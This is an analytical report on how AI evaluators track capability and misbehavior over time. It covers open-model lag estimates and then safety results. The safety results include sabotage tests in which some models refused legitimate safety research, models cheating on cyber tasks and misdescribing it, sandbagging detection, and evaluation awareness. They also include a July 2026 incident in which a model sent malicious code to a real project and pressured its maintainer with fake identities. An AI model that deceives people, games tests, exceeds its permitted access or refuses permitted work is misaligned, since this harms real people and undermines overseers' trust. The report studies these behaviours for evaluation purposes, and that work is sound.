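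The estimate is also less certain when an AI model takes few tests. In the joint assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI based their estimate of its cyber ability on ExploitBench alone and gave it a wider margin of error than the other models. The one-parameter model also treats ability as one quantity, so a single score can hide large differences between subjects. An AI model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a score in between that depends on how much weight each subject has.

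### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month lag

That weighting caused an argument in May 2026, when CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

The center ran DeepSeek's model on its own cloud servers with the developer's recommended settings. It used nine benchmarks in five subjects, and weighted the subjects equally and the benchmarks equally within each subject. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved, except on ARC-AGI-2, where it shows the average score across tasks.

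| Subject | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
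| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All | Points, with 95% interval | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

GPT-5.5 is rated 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, which means its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. Their success rates on whole benchmarks differ by less than this, probably because benchmarks include tasks that are too easy or too hard for both models.

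The center plots each model's score against its release date and draws a straight line through the American models that beat all their predecessors. A Chinese model's lag is the time between when the American frontier reached its score and when the Chinese model came out. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

If the American frontier rose from GPT-5's level of about 800 points to GPT-5.5's 1260 in those eight months, it gained roughly 58 points a month. At that rate, the interval of ± 28 points on DeepSeek's score amounts to about half a month of lag either way, so chance in the results matters little. The choice of benchmarks matters much more, because a 100-point change in the score would move the lag by nearly two months.

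### Objections to the benchmarks

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, traced most of the gap to three of the nine benchmarks: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek's model beat Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the other six. Counting only the nine benchmarks in the table, these three have half the total weight. CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 count for a fifth each because each is the only test in its subject, and PortBench counts for a tenth.

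Brand and Lambert criticized each of the three benchmarks. The center ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking challenges, on DeepSeek's model and estimated the remaining results with item response theory. PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another language, is the center's own private test, so outsiders can't check it. The center also scored ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, differently from the public leaderboard.

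The center chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it did not pick tests that made DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. It had reason to use non-public tests, since a developer may have trained its model on public questions. That doesn't explain the results on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which the center describes as public. The same pattern appeared in July with a second Chinese developer, Z.ai, which placed its GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

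Choosing the tests in advance protects a single evaluation from cherry-picking, but it protects a series less because the center can still change the set between evaluations. By July it had dropped ARC-AGI-2, leaving abstract reasoning untested, and added ExploitBench. It judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. The shorter lag could mean that GLM-5.2 was stronger relative to the frontier than DeepSeek V4 Pro, or that the new set favored Chinese models more than the old one did. Running both models on both sets would distinguish these explanations.

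Brand and Lambert also object to the center's scaffold, a simple loop with a fixed budget. Programmers instead use tools such as Claude Code, which the models were trained to work with. The UK institute found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised average success on SWE-bench, a set of software problems, by almost 40%. The wording of instructions also affects scores, which were 5–10% lower in mathematics when the US center left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

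A common scaffold lets the evaluator compare models rather than the software around them. A plain setup understates every model's ability, so it overstates the lag only if open models lose more from it than closed ones do. If closed models gain more from their developers' own tools, the real gap is wider than the center's figure. Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier in real use, while Lambert thinks closed models are further ahead.

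Critics also pointed to indexes with different results. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that the center probably has its own political agenda, and that an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis shows a steady gap where the center shows a widening one. Epoch AI's index, which also uses item response theory, has shown a gap of between 3 and 7 months since early 2025. The average since January 2026 was four months, or 8 index points. Epoch AI compared this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

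That comparison uses the same two models that mark the ends of the gap the US center measured. The center found DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5 while GPT-5.5 led, and estimated the gap at eight months. So the two organizations may agree fairly well on how much weaker the best open models are and disagree mostly on how to convert that into months. Epoch AI's figure is also an average over several months, while the center's is for one model, which would account for some of the difference.

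### The British estimate for cyber

UK AISI's own July 2026 estimate, that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, covers cyber skills only. The institute matched each open model with the strongest closed models that had scored about the same and counted the months between their releases. To keep the comparison with earlier years fair, it used a fixed subset of 70 tasks from its suite of 96 and gave each model five attempts per task with the usual limit of 2.5 million tokens.

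On these tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and this held at all four difficulty levels. The matches stayed the same when the institute used the full suite with 50 million tokens per task. Using different tasks, the US center also matched GLM-5.2's cyber skills with those of Opus 4.6.

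The institute's cyber ranges gave a longer lag. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then, so DeepSeek's lag was more than seven months, above the institute's headline estimate of 4 to 7 months. The institute treats its ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few. A model can also stall on a range because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan, and the step count doesn't show which.

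The earlier British range of 6 to 10 months comes from internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. Other estimates from the same period vary with the subject and the method:

| Estimate | Subject | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, open models of January–September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| UK AISI, December 2025, from outside data | General | 4–8 months |
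| CAISI, May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026, GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026, GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026, GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The institute's figure was already changing before July. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior official at the institute, put the gap at five to seven months in early June, before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. The October estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is at the upper end of the British range, so the narrowing may not have continued. But Epoch AI uses its own index, so only the two British figures are directly comparable over time.

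A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean that open models are closer in ability. If the frontier horizon doubles every $T$ months and open models are $L$ months behind, closed models can handle tasks that are longer by a factor of

$$2^{L/T}$$

The middle of each British range puts open models 8 months behind closed ones in 2025 and 5.5 months behind in 2026. If the doubling time also fell, from 8 months to 4.7, the factor between their task lengths rose from 2 to about 2.3, even though the lag shrank. If the doubling time was 4.7 months throughout, the factor fell from about 3.3 to 2.3. The lag matters to people preparing defenses, because it is roughly how long they have before anyone can download a model as capable of attacks as today's best. The factor is more useful for comparing what the two kinds of model can do at a given moment.

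### The other series in the trends report

The UK institute's first trends report, from December 2025, covers more than 30 models and several subjects besides cyber. The table gives the earliest and latest values in the main series.

| Measure | Early value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks completed | Under 9%, late 2023 | 50%, late 2025 |
| Length of cyber task completed half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over 1 hour, mid-2025 |
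| Hour-long software tasks completed | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Simplified self-replication tasks completed | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions, compared with PhD-level experts | 40% below, 2022 | 60% above, 2025 |
| Advice on failed biology experiments, compared with experts | First above, mid-2024 | Almost 90% above, 2025 |
| Expert time needed to break the safeguards of a leading system | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, six months later |

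The rows with success rates are easier to compare as odds. Success on apprentice cyber tasks rose from 9% to 50%, a gain of 41 percentage points, while success on hour-long software tasks rose from 5% to 40%, a gain of 35. But the odds of success rose about tenfold for the cyber tasks and thirteenfold for the software tasks, so the software tasks improved more by this measure, which a chart of percentages would not show. For the self-replication tasks, the odds rose by a factor of nearly 30.

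The biology rows use the score of human experts as their reference. PhD-level experts scored 38% on the institute's biology questions, so "60% above" means that the best model scored about 61%. An expert score is a useful reference because it stays the same when new models arrive, but the percentage above it has a maximum. Experts scored 44% on the questions about failed biology experiments, so a perfect score would be 127% above theirs. The best models are already almost 90% above, with a score of about 83%, so this series can't rise much further.

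In chemistry, experts scored 48%, and the models' lead was smaller. Models also learned to write laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. The institute grades these out of 10, and a score below 5 means that an essential part is missing. The first protocols to pass appeared in late 2024, and the institute confirmed in a real laboratory that some of them could be carried out. In a separate trial, people without scientific training wrote protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a workable one were 4.7 times as high for those using AI as for those with only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). AI very likely helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

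The safeguards row is the weakest of the series because it includes only two systems. Both were among the best defended of their time, and the tests covered only biological misuse, where companies have put in the most effort. The institute found much less progress for other kinds of request and for open models, and it got around the safeguards of every system it tested. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack either. In a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

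It makes sense to draw a capability trend through the best result so far, because a dangerous ability exists as soon as one model has it. For safeguards, tracking the weakest among each period's leading models would be more useful than tracking the strongest, because an attacker can choose the most poorly defended model that is capable enough for the job.

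## Tracking misbehavior when models recognize tests

A baseline for misbehavior is harder to keep than one for ability. A model that completes a long attack on a simulated network has shown that it has the skill, but a model that behaves well in a test may still behave badly in another situation.

Results for Claude Mythos 5.1 show how much misbehavior rates depend on the test scenario. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of its simulation runs with the model. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in the UK institute's own simulations, the same model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 0.3% of runs. Both figures can be right, since the two groups used different scenarios and counted different actions. Both are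 also improvements on Mythos 5, which scored roughly 80% in Anthropic's simulations and 60% in the institute's. But the behavior became less than three times rarer by Anthropic's figures and 200 times rarer by the institute's. Misbehavior rates are only comparable between models tested on the same scenarios.

The other difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it may be in a test. A model that recognizes this may behave better than it otherwise would, so evaluators may record an improvement that does not carry over to real use.

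### Sabotage tests, November 2025 and April 2026

AI companies use their own models for research, including research on keeping later models under control. A model with aims of its own could do that work badly on purpose. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes the first tests for this, on Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. The full report, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), also covers OpenAI's GPT-5.

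The institute built its tests on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which a second AI model follows a written scenario and plays both the user and the computer system. The tested model acts as a research assistant inside an AI company and must change, improve or monitor an AI model's behavior. The institute varied the purpose of the research, the method, whether the tested model worked alone, and whether the model to be changed was the tested model itself.

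An automatic judge flagged a few runs as sabotage. Staff read a subset of them and found only false alarms, so the institute reported no sabotage by any of the four models. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot often refused the work, for example when the research would make models less autonomous. Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help the institute's staff with a project on making models report that they were not in a test. It agreed after a researcher explained in writing why the work mattered, but the Opus 4.5 snapshot still refused after the same explanation. A model that refuses a task cannot sabotage it, so frequent refusals weaken a finding of no sabotage.

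By April 2026 the institute had 297 scenarios, and the models worked alone in all of them. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Again no model sabotaged the research unprompted, and this time the two newest models almost never refused, which makes the result more convincing than November's. A low rate of sabotage is still possible. If the institute ran each scenario once, a model that sabotaged 1% of the time would have a $0.99^{297}\approx5\%$ chance of not doing so in any of them.

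A series that stays at zero can't show which of two models is safer, a weakness it shares with saturated capability tests. The institute therefore added a test in which the model takes over a task where earlier steps have already begun to sabotage the research. The model can point out the problem or carry on with the sabotage. Mythos Preview carried on 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. When the earlier steps included reasoning about sabotage and the model carried on, Mythos Preview's account to the user didn't match its own reasoning 65% of the time, while the rate for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was 5–8%.

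These percentages can be used to compare the four models, but there are no comparable figures from November. Models in real use may also rarely inherit half-finished sabotage, though it could happen if one AI model takes over another's work. The two rounds of ordinary sabotage tests are hard to compare too. They share a design, but no model was tested in both, so there is no reference model to show whether the new scenarios were easier or harder, and the change of scenarios could explain part of the drop in refusals.

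### Cheating on cyber tasks

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers how models behave during ordinary capability tests. It defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action outside the task's scope or against the rules. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. An automated monitor read the record of each run, and AISI treats the resulting rates as minimums because the monitor may miss some cheating.

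Constantin gives the rates for the five models, each from 475 runs:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the differences between models from the same company could be due to chance. OpenAI's models cheated in 12.7% of runs on average and Anthropic's in 8.5%, a gap of more than three standard errors, which is probably not due to chance. These estimates treat every run as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger if many runs repeat the same tasks. The institute found no clear link between cheating and ability, and it thinks the way a company trains its models matters more.

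The three OpenAI models come close to a proper series, since they are successive releases that one evaluator tested on the same tasks. They cheated at a steady rate of about one run in eight. This rate doesn't measure how serious the cheating was, because a run in which a model searches the web for the answer counts the same as one in which it attacks the test system. In one misconfigured test that was impossible to solve, a model tried to get into the institute's testing infrastructure and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but the institute warns that the consequences of cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate never changes.

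Evaluators have to read the record of what the models did, not just ask them about it. When asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

Cheating can also distort the ability series by making a model look more skilled than it is. The institute's staff read transcripts by hand to keep successes achieved by cheating out of the published scores. The institute also notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Hamin and Edelman discuss the same problem for the US center in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*.

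Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, would distort the ability series in the other direction. A model that recognized a test of dangerous skills could fail on purpose and receive a lower score. In December 2025 UK AISI published an "auditing game" that compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging. In such a game, one team prepares models, some of which hide their ability, and another team tries to identify the ones that do. The institute's list of posts includes no rates of deliberate underperformance for successive frontier models, so there is no baseline for it yet. The trend in ability would be accurate only if every generation held back equally, which is least likely when newer models are better at recognizing tests.

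### The July 2026 incident

The most serious misbehavior on the British record happened in a test of capability rather than behavior. In late July 2026, the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. The models had open internet access, and the institute had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff found that a model had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. They declared an incident, stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, then reviewed the other runs. AISI counted 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in ten of the 122 runs, over four days. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five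 models took none in their combined 44 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, a real person with no connection to the test, to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The model also tried to deceive other people directly, and the institute had never before seen a model do this to real people. The institute's investigation found no resulting harm, but it wrote that the model came close to succeeding in several cases. The institute told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the model had left behind.

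Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. The institute thinks Mythos 5 did so because it kept looking for a way to finish a very hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it seem that no solution existed within the rules. But the model also overstepped in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

Nine runs in 43 is 21%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 36%. That interval is too narrow because the runs affected one another, with some models finding and using accounts and other material that earlier runs had left online. The mistaken instructions also applied to only some of the runs. The 21% is therefore a poor starting point for a series, and nobody could responsibly repeat the test with real people to get a second figure.

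The incident bears directly on the gradual acceptance of risk because it happened to the evaluator. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models, and it admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It had perhaps the best public record of how fast models' cyber skills were growing, yet it kept a precaution suited to weaker models. The alert came from general security monitoring, since nobody had set up monitoring of the tests as they ran. After the incident, the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and redesigned them.

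### Replaying the incident

On 23 October 2026 the institute and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated characters. The episode would be less worrying if the model had good reason to think so. To test whether it did, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the run from just before the model submitted the code. In long tasks, the software regularly condenses the work so far into a summary that the model continues from. The researchers added from 0 to 16 facts to that summary, in steps of two, showing that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They ran each model 25 times at each step, for 225 runs per model. Another AI model simulated the internet, so nobody outside was at risk.

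With all 16 facts in the summary, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every run. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, it said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope once the summary contained about four of the facts. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, but Mythos 5 still continued in three of 25 runs.

The other models in the main comparison, apart from Claude Opus 5.5, also often continued an attack that they said would harm a real person. This result depends somewhat on the question's wording. When the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

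The institute thinks Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching conclusions that let it finish the task. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked about the maintainer. All of them supported the claim that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model. For example, it took the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, even though Anthropic had released it in June of that year. The institute suspects that training which rewards finishing tasks encourages this, but it has no access to the details of Anthropic's training and calls its evidence indirect.

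Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the main transcript and the eight other runs in which Mythos 5 overstepped. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. The two organizations shared findings while they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent investigations would give. UK AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

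The institute and Anthropic disagree about why the models that came after Mythos 5 behaved much better. XenoSpectrum describes the competing explanations as improved training and awareness of being evaluated. The institute writes that it can't confidently credit better alignment, because awareness rose substantially at the same time. Anthropic must therefore be the side that gives more credit to training. Unlike the institute, it knows how the models were trained, but it also has an interest in the more flattering explanation.

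### Eight models in the same scenarios

The incident led to the institute's best series of misbehavior measurements. Institute staff used an AI model to write 100 scenarios, each with a hard cyber challenge, a record of failed attempts and internet access that seemed to be on by accident. All the tool results were simulated. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) first used the scenarios on three OpenAI models. In September, their paper, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, reported that GPT-6 Astra had tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5.

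The October investigation extended the comparison to eight models and found 32%, 7% and 0% for the same three. The small differences suggest that the measure is fairly stable. The table shows how often each model reached that last stage and the main reason in its reasoning for stopping earlier.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
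| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

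All eight models can be compared because they faced the same scenarios and the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards. OpenAI's rate rose with each release, while Anthropic's fell to nearly zero after Mythos 5. Plotting all frontier models as a single line would hide both trends.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged the attack out of bounds, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone further. A rising rate of misbehavior can therefore partly reflect greater skill, and the institute suggests this might explain some of the increase from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. The rate for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because the model ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

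Test results depend on the instructions as well as the model. On the ten scenarios that had provoked the most misbehavior from GPT-6 Astra in early testing, the model reached the last stage in 26 of 50 runs (52%). When Souly and colleagues added one sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49 (8%). If a future evaluator clarified the task's wording, the resulting drop could be mistaken for better behavior in a newer generation of models.

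GPT-6 Astra also asked for permission to take a particular action in 82% of runs on those ten scenarios, which the two older models never did. The only reply was an automatic message telling it to use its best judgment, which it treated as approval in 44% of runs. The rate might have been very different if an evaluator had given a real answer.

### How often models suspect a test

In Anthropic's own audits, four successive models showed evaluation awareness in 32%, 35%, 36% and 43% of transcripts. In a test that a UK institute published in December 2026, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The institute also finds newer models harder to monitor.

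These figures do not form one series because the scenarios and the definitions of awareness differ. In the institute's tests from November 2025, the share of cases in which a model mentioned a possible test fell from 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5 to 17.1% for the Opus 4.5 snapshot, both with step-by-step reasoning turned on. The counting method also affects the result. Petri can rewind a conversation when the tested model becomes suspicious and try a different approach, so one run may have several branches. Awareness looks lower if an evaluator counts it only in the last branch rather than in any branch.

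A model may mention testing without believing that it is being tested. Models often raise the possibility and then reason as if the situation were real. They may also suspect a test without mentioning it. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs in the eight-model comparison, but when the researchers later asked it what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time. GPT-5 never mentioned a test in November 2025, but the institute could not read its full reasoning.

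Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. A model that thinks its conduct is being tested has a reason to behave, but one that thinks only that its targets are fake may see no reason to leave them alone. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. Its 32% result may therefore overstate what it would do on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main replays of the incident for this reason, so a model's suspicion can lead researchers to drop it from a series.

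The institute nevertheless recommends counting misbehavior as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. In July, Mythos 5 said that real people were part of a simulation. OpenAI also found that models claimed to be in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real.

### Two readings of a falling rate

The drop from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0% for Opus 5.5 has two possible explanations. Anthropic may have trained its newer models to respect limits, or the newer models may respect limits when they suspect a test of their conduct. Let $a$ be the share of runs in which the model suspects such a test, $q$ its rate of misbehavior when it doesn't, and $q'$ its rate when it does. The evaluator records

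$$r=(1-a)\,q+a\,q'$$

but wants to know $q$, the rate for a model that thinks nobody is checking. Since $q'$ can't be below zero, the recorded rate sets a limit:

$$q\le\frac{r}{1-a}$$

For Mythos 5, with $r$ at 60% and $a$ at 2%, the limit is 61%, so awareness hardly matters. In an invented case that borrows the figure for Mythos 5.2, a later model is suspicious in 96% of 300 runs and never misbehaves. Only the other 12 runs show how it acts without suspicion. No misbehavior in 12 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%, so the evaluator couldn't rule out that the model misbehaves as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, at 7%. This is the worst case, because a model that considers the possibility of a test and dismisses it may act just as it would have without the thought, and those runs would then be evidence too.

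The available evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic's newer models improved because of better training or because they recognized tests. Most of them gave scope or harm as their main reason for stopping, as better training should produce, but a model that suspected a test of its conduct might give the same reason. Järviniemi and colleagues read transcripts from Opus 5.5 and found that it generally didn't attack when it suspected an alignment test. Test awareness probably accounts for part of the improvement, at least for that model.

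### What would tell them apart

The most direct check is to make the test harder to recognize and see whether misbehavior rises. The institute has worked on this since 2025. It rebuilt Petri's simulated environment to resemble Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and collected records of its own staff using the real tool. It then had the simulation reproduce the same everyday tasks and asked models which records came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

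The models could still recognize the sabotage scenarios as tests, mostly because a request to change an AI model's values is unusual however realistic the surroundings are. Better software can't remove that clue, but a model might be equally suspicious of such a request in real use, and then the test would still predict its behavior. The surroundings can also reveal a test. In April 2026 the institute put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a closed test environment, and the agent worked out the institute's name despite precautions.

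If an evaluator makes the scenarios more realistic, it should run an old model such as Mythos 5 on both versions. Mythos 5 rarely voiced suspicion, so a change in its misbehavior rate would mostly reflect the new scenarios. If its rate stayed the same while a newer model's rose, test recognition would be the likelier reason the newer model behaved well on the old version. An evaluator with white-box access could also try to weaken a model's internal signs of recognizing a test and measure whether its behavior changes.

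Developers could help by disclosing whether they trained a model on scenarios like those in the test. Such training could lower the misbehavior rate on those scenarios without changing how the model behaves elsewhere.

Evidence from situations that weren't tests of conduct would be harder to fake, but it is rare and easy to miss. On 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. In all four cases, the models had been told that they were in a simulation without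 internet access, which makes their behavior more excusable than Mythos 5's in the British test. An outside evaluator can't do a search like this without the developer's transcripts. The UK institute is now checking its own past tests for similar behavior, and could find misbehavior in generations of models that had appeared to have none.

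## Publishing results that others can compare

A government can keep a good baseline without publishing it, because its officials have all the scores and can compare the newest model with the first. Legislators, journalists, other evaluators and the companies' customers depend on what the testers release, and a percentage alone is of little use to them.

### What a reader has to know

To compare a new score with an old one, an outsider needs the model's name and version, the dates, the version of the test, the settings, the size of the error, and a note of anything that changed. The US center's reports from July 2026 show why the more routine details matter.

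Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI dated its report on the model 8 July but released it on 17 July, and the text gives the developer's market value as of the later date. A trend line should use the June date, because plotting the model at 17 July would add a month to its lag behind the American frontier.

Settings can mislead even when the testers publish them. For its hacking challenges the center allowed each model one million "weighted" tokens, in which a token the model writes counts in full, a new token it reads counts 23%, and every token it reads, including repeats, counts another 2%. Suppose (invented figures) that a model writes 100,000 tokens, reads 300,000 new ones and, because it rereads its own history at every step, reads 10 million in total. The weighted count is

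$$100{,}000+0.23\times300{,}000+0.02\times10{,}000{,}000=369{,}000$$

A plain count of everything the model read and wrote would be 10.1 million. The center's limit of one million may therefore allow more than the UK institute's 2.5 million, depending on how the institute counts rereading.

The error bars differ too. CAISI used standard errors in its chart of ExploitBench results for GLM-5.2. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI used 95% confidence intervals in their chart for Kimi K3 on the same benchmark. A 95% interval is about twice as long, so the results in the second chart look less certain even where the uncertainty is the same. GLM-5.2's score also changed, from 21.4% in its own report to 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment. The first score has a standard error of 0.9 points. If the second has a similar one, the gap is about two standard errors of the difference. Chance could just about explain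 a gap that size, but so could a change in settings, and readers can't tell which it was without a note from the testers.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, includes a test of how closely a model follows the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. The center had added questions since its previous report, and it warned readers that the two sets of scores were not directly comparable. But it updated the evaluation's web page in January 2026 without listing the changes.

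### The British record

The UK institute has published results in three forms, and they differ in how much an outsider can do with them.

| | Joint reports, late 2024 | Trends report, December 2025 | Posts on single models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Named | Unnamed | Named |
| Version | Dated identifiers in the Sonnet report | Original release date, sometimes with a later checkpoint's score | "Newer checkpoint", without an identifier |
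| Tests | Public and private, with the number of tasks | Mostly private, without details of high-risk tasks | Private, with the names of the cyber ranges |
| Settings | Attempts and message limits | Usually ten attempts per task | Attempts and token limits |
| Error | Readers can calculate it from the counts | Standard errors | Readers can calculate it for the ranges |

The 2024 reports are the most useful of the three. They contain enough detail for a reader to notice that one of o1's two published scores on the apprentice tasks is arithmetically impossible. But each covers one model at one moment, and the institute did not continue them as a series.

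The AI Security Institute then published almost nothing about named models for a year. When it released its trends report on 18 December 2025, it said it had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. By then it had tested more than 30 models, but only about five had been the main subject of published results under their own names: the upgraded Sonnet, o1 and the three Claude models in the alignment tests of November 2025. The institute said it was going public because of the pace of progress, which people outside government needed evidence to understand.

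The AI Security Institute wrote that the trends report was not meant to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". Companies lend their models voluntarily, and might do so less readily if the results were published as a ranking.

Anonymity makes the results hard to check, though. Outside evaluators can't run the same models to verify the scores, and readers can't follow a model from the cyber chart to the biology chart. Leaving out the names doesn't hide very much either, because the charts plot models by release date and anyone who knows the launch dates could probably guess several of the names.

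Anonymity is easier to defend for safeguard results. The institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took experts many hours to jailbreak. Naming the weak systems would help a hospital choose a chatbot, but it would also help criminals find one to misuse. If the institute waited until developers had had time to fix the weaknesses, the names would still be useful to the hospital and less useful to criminals.

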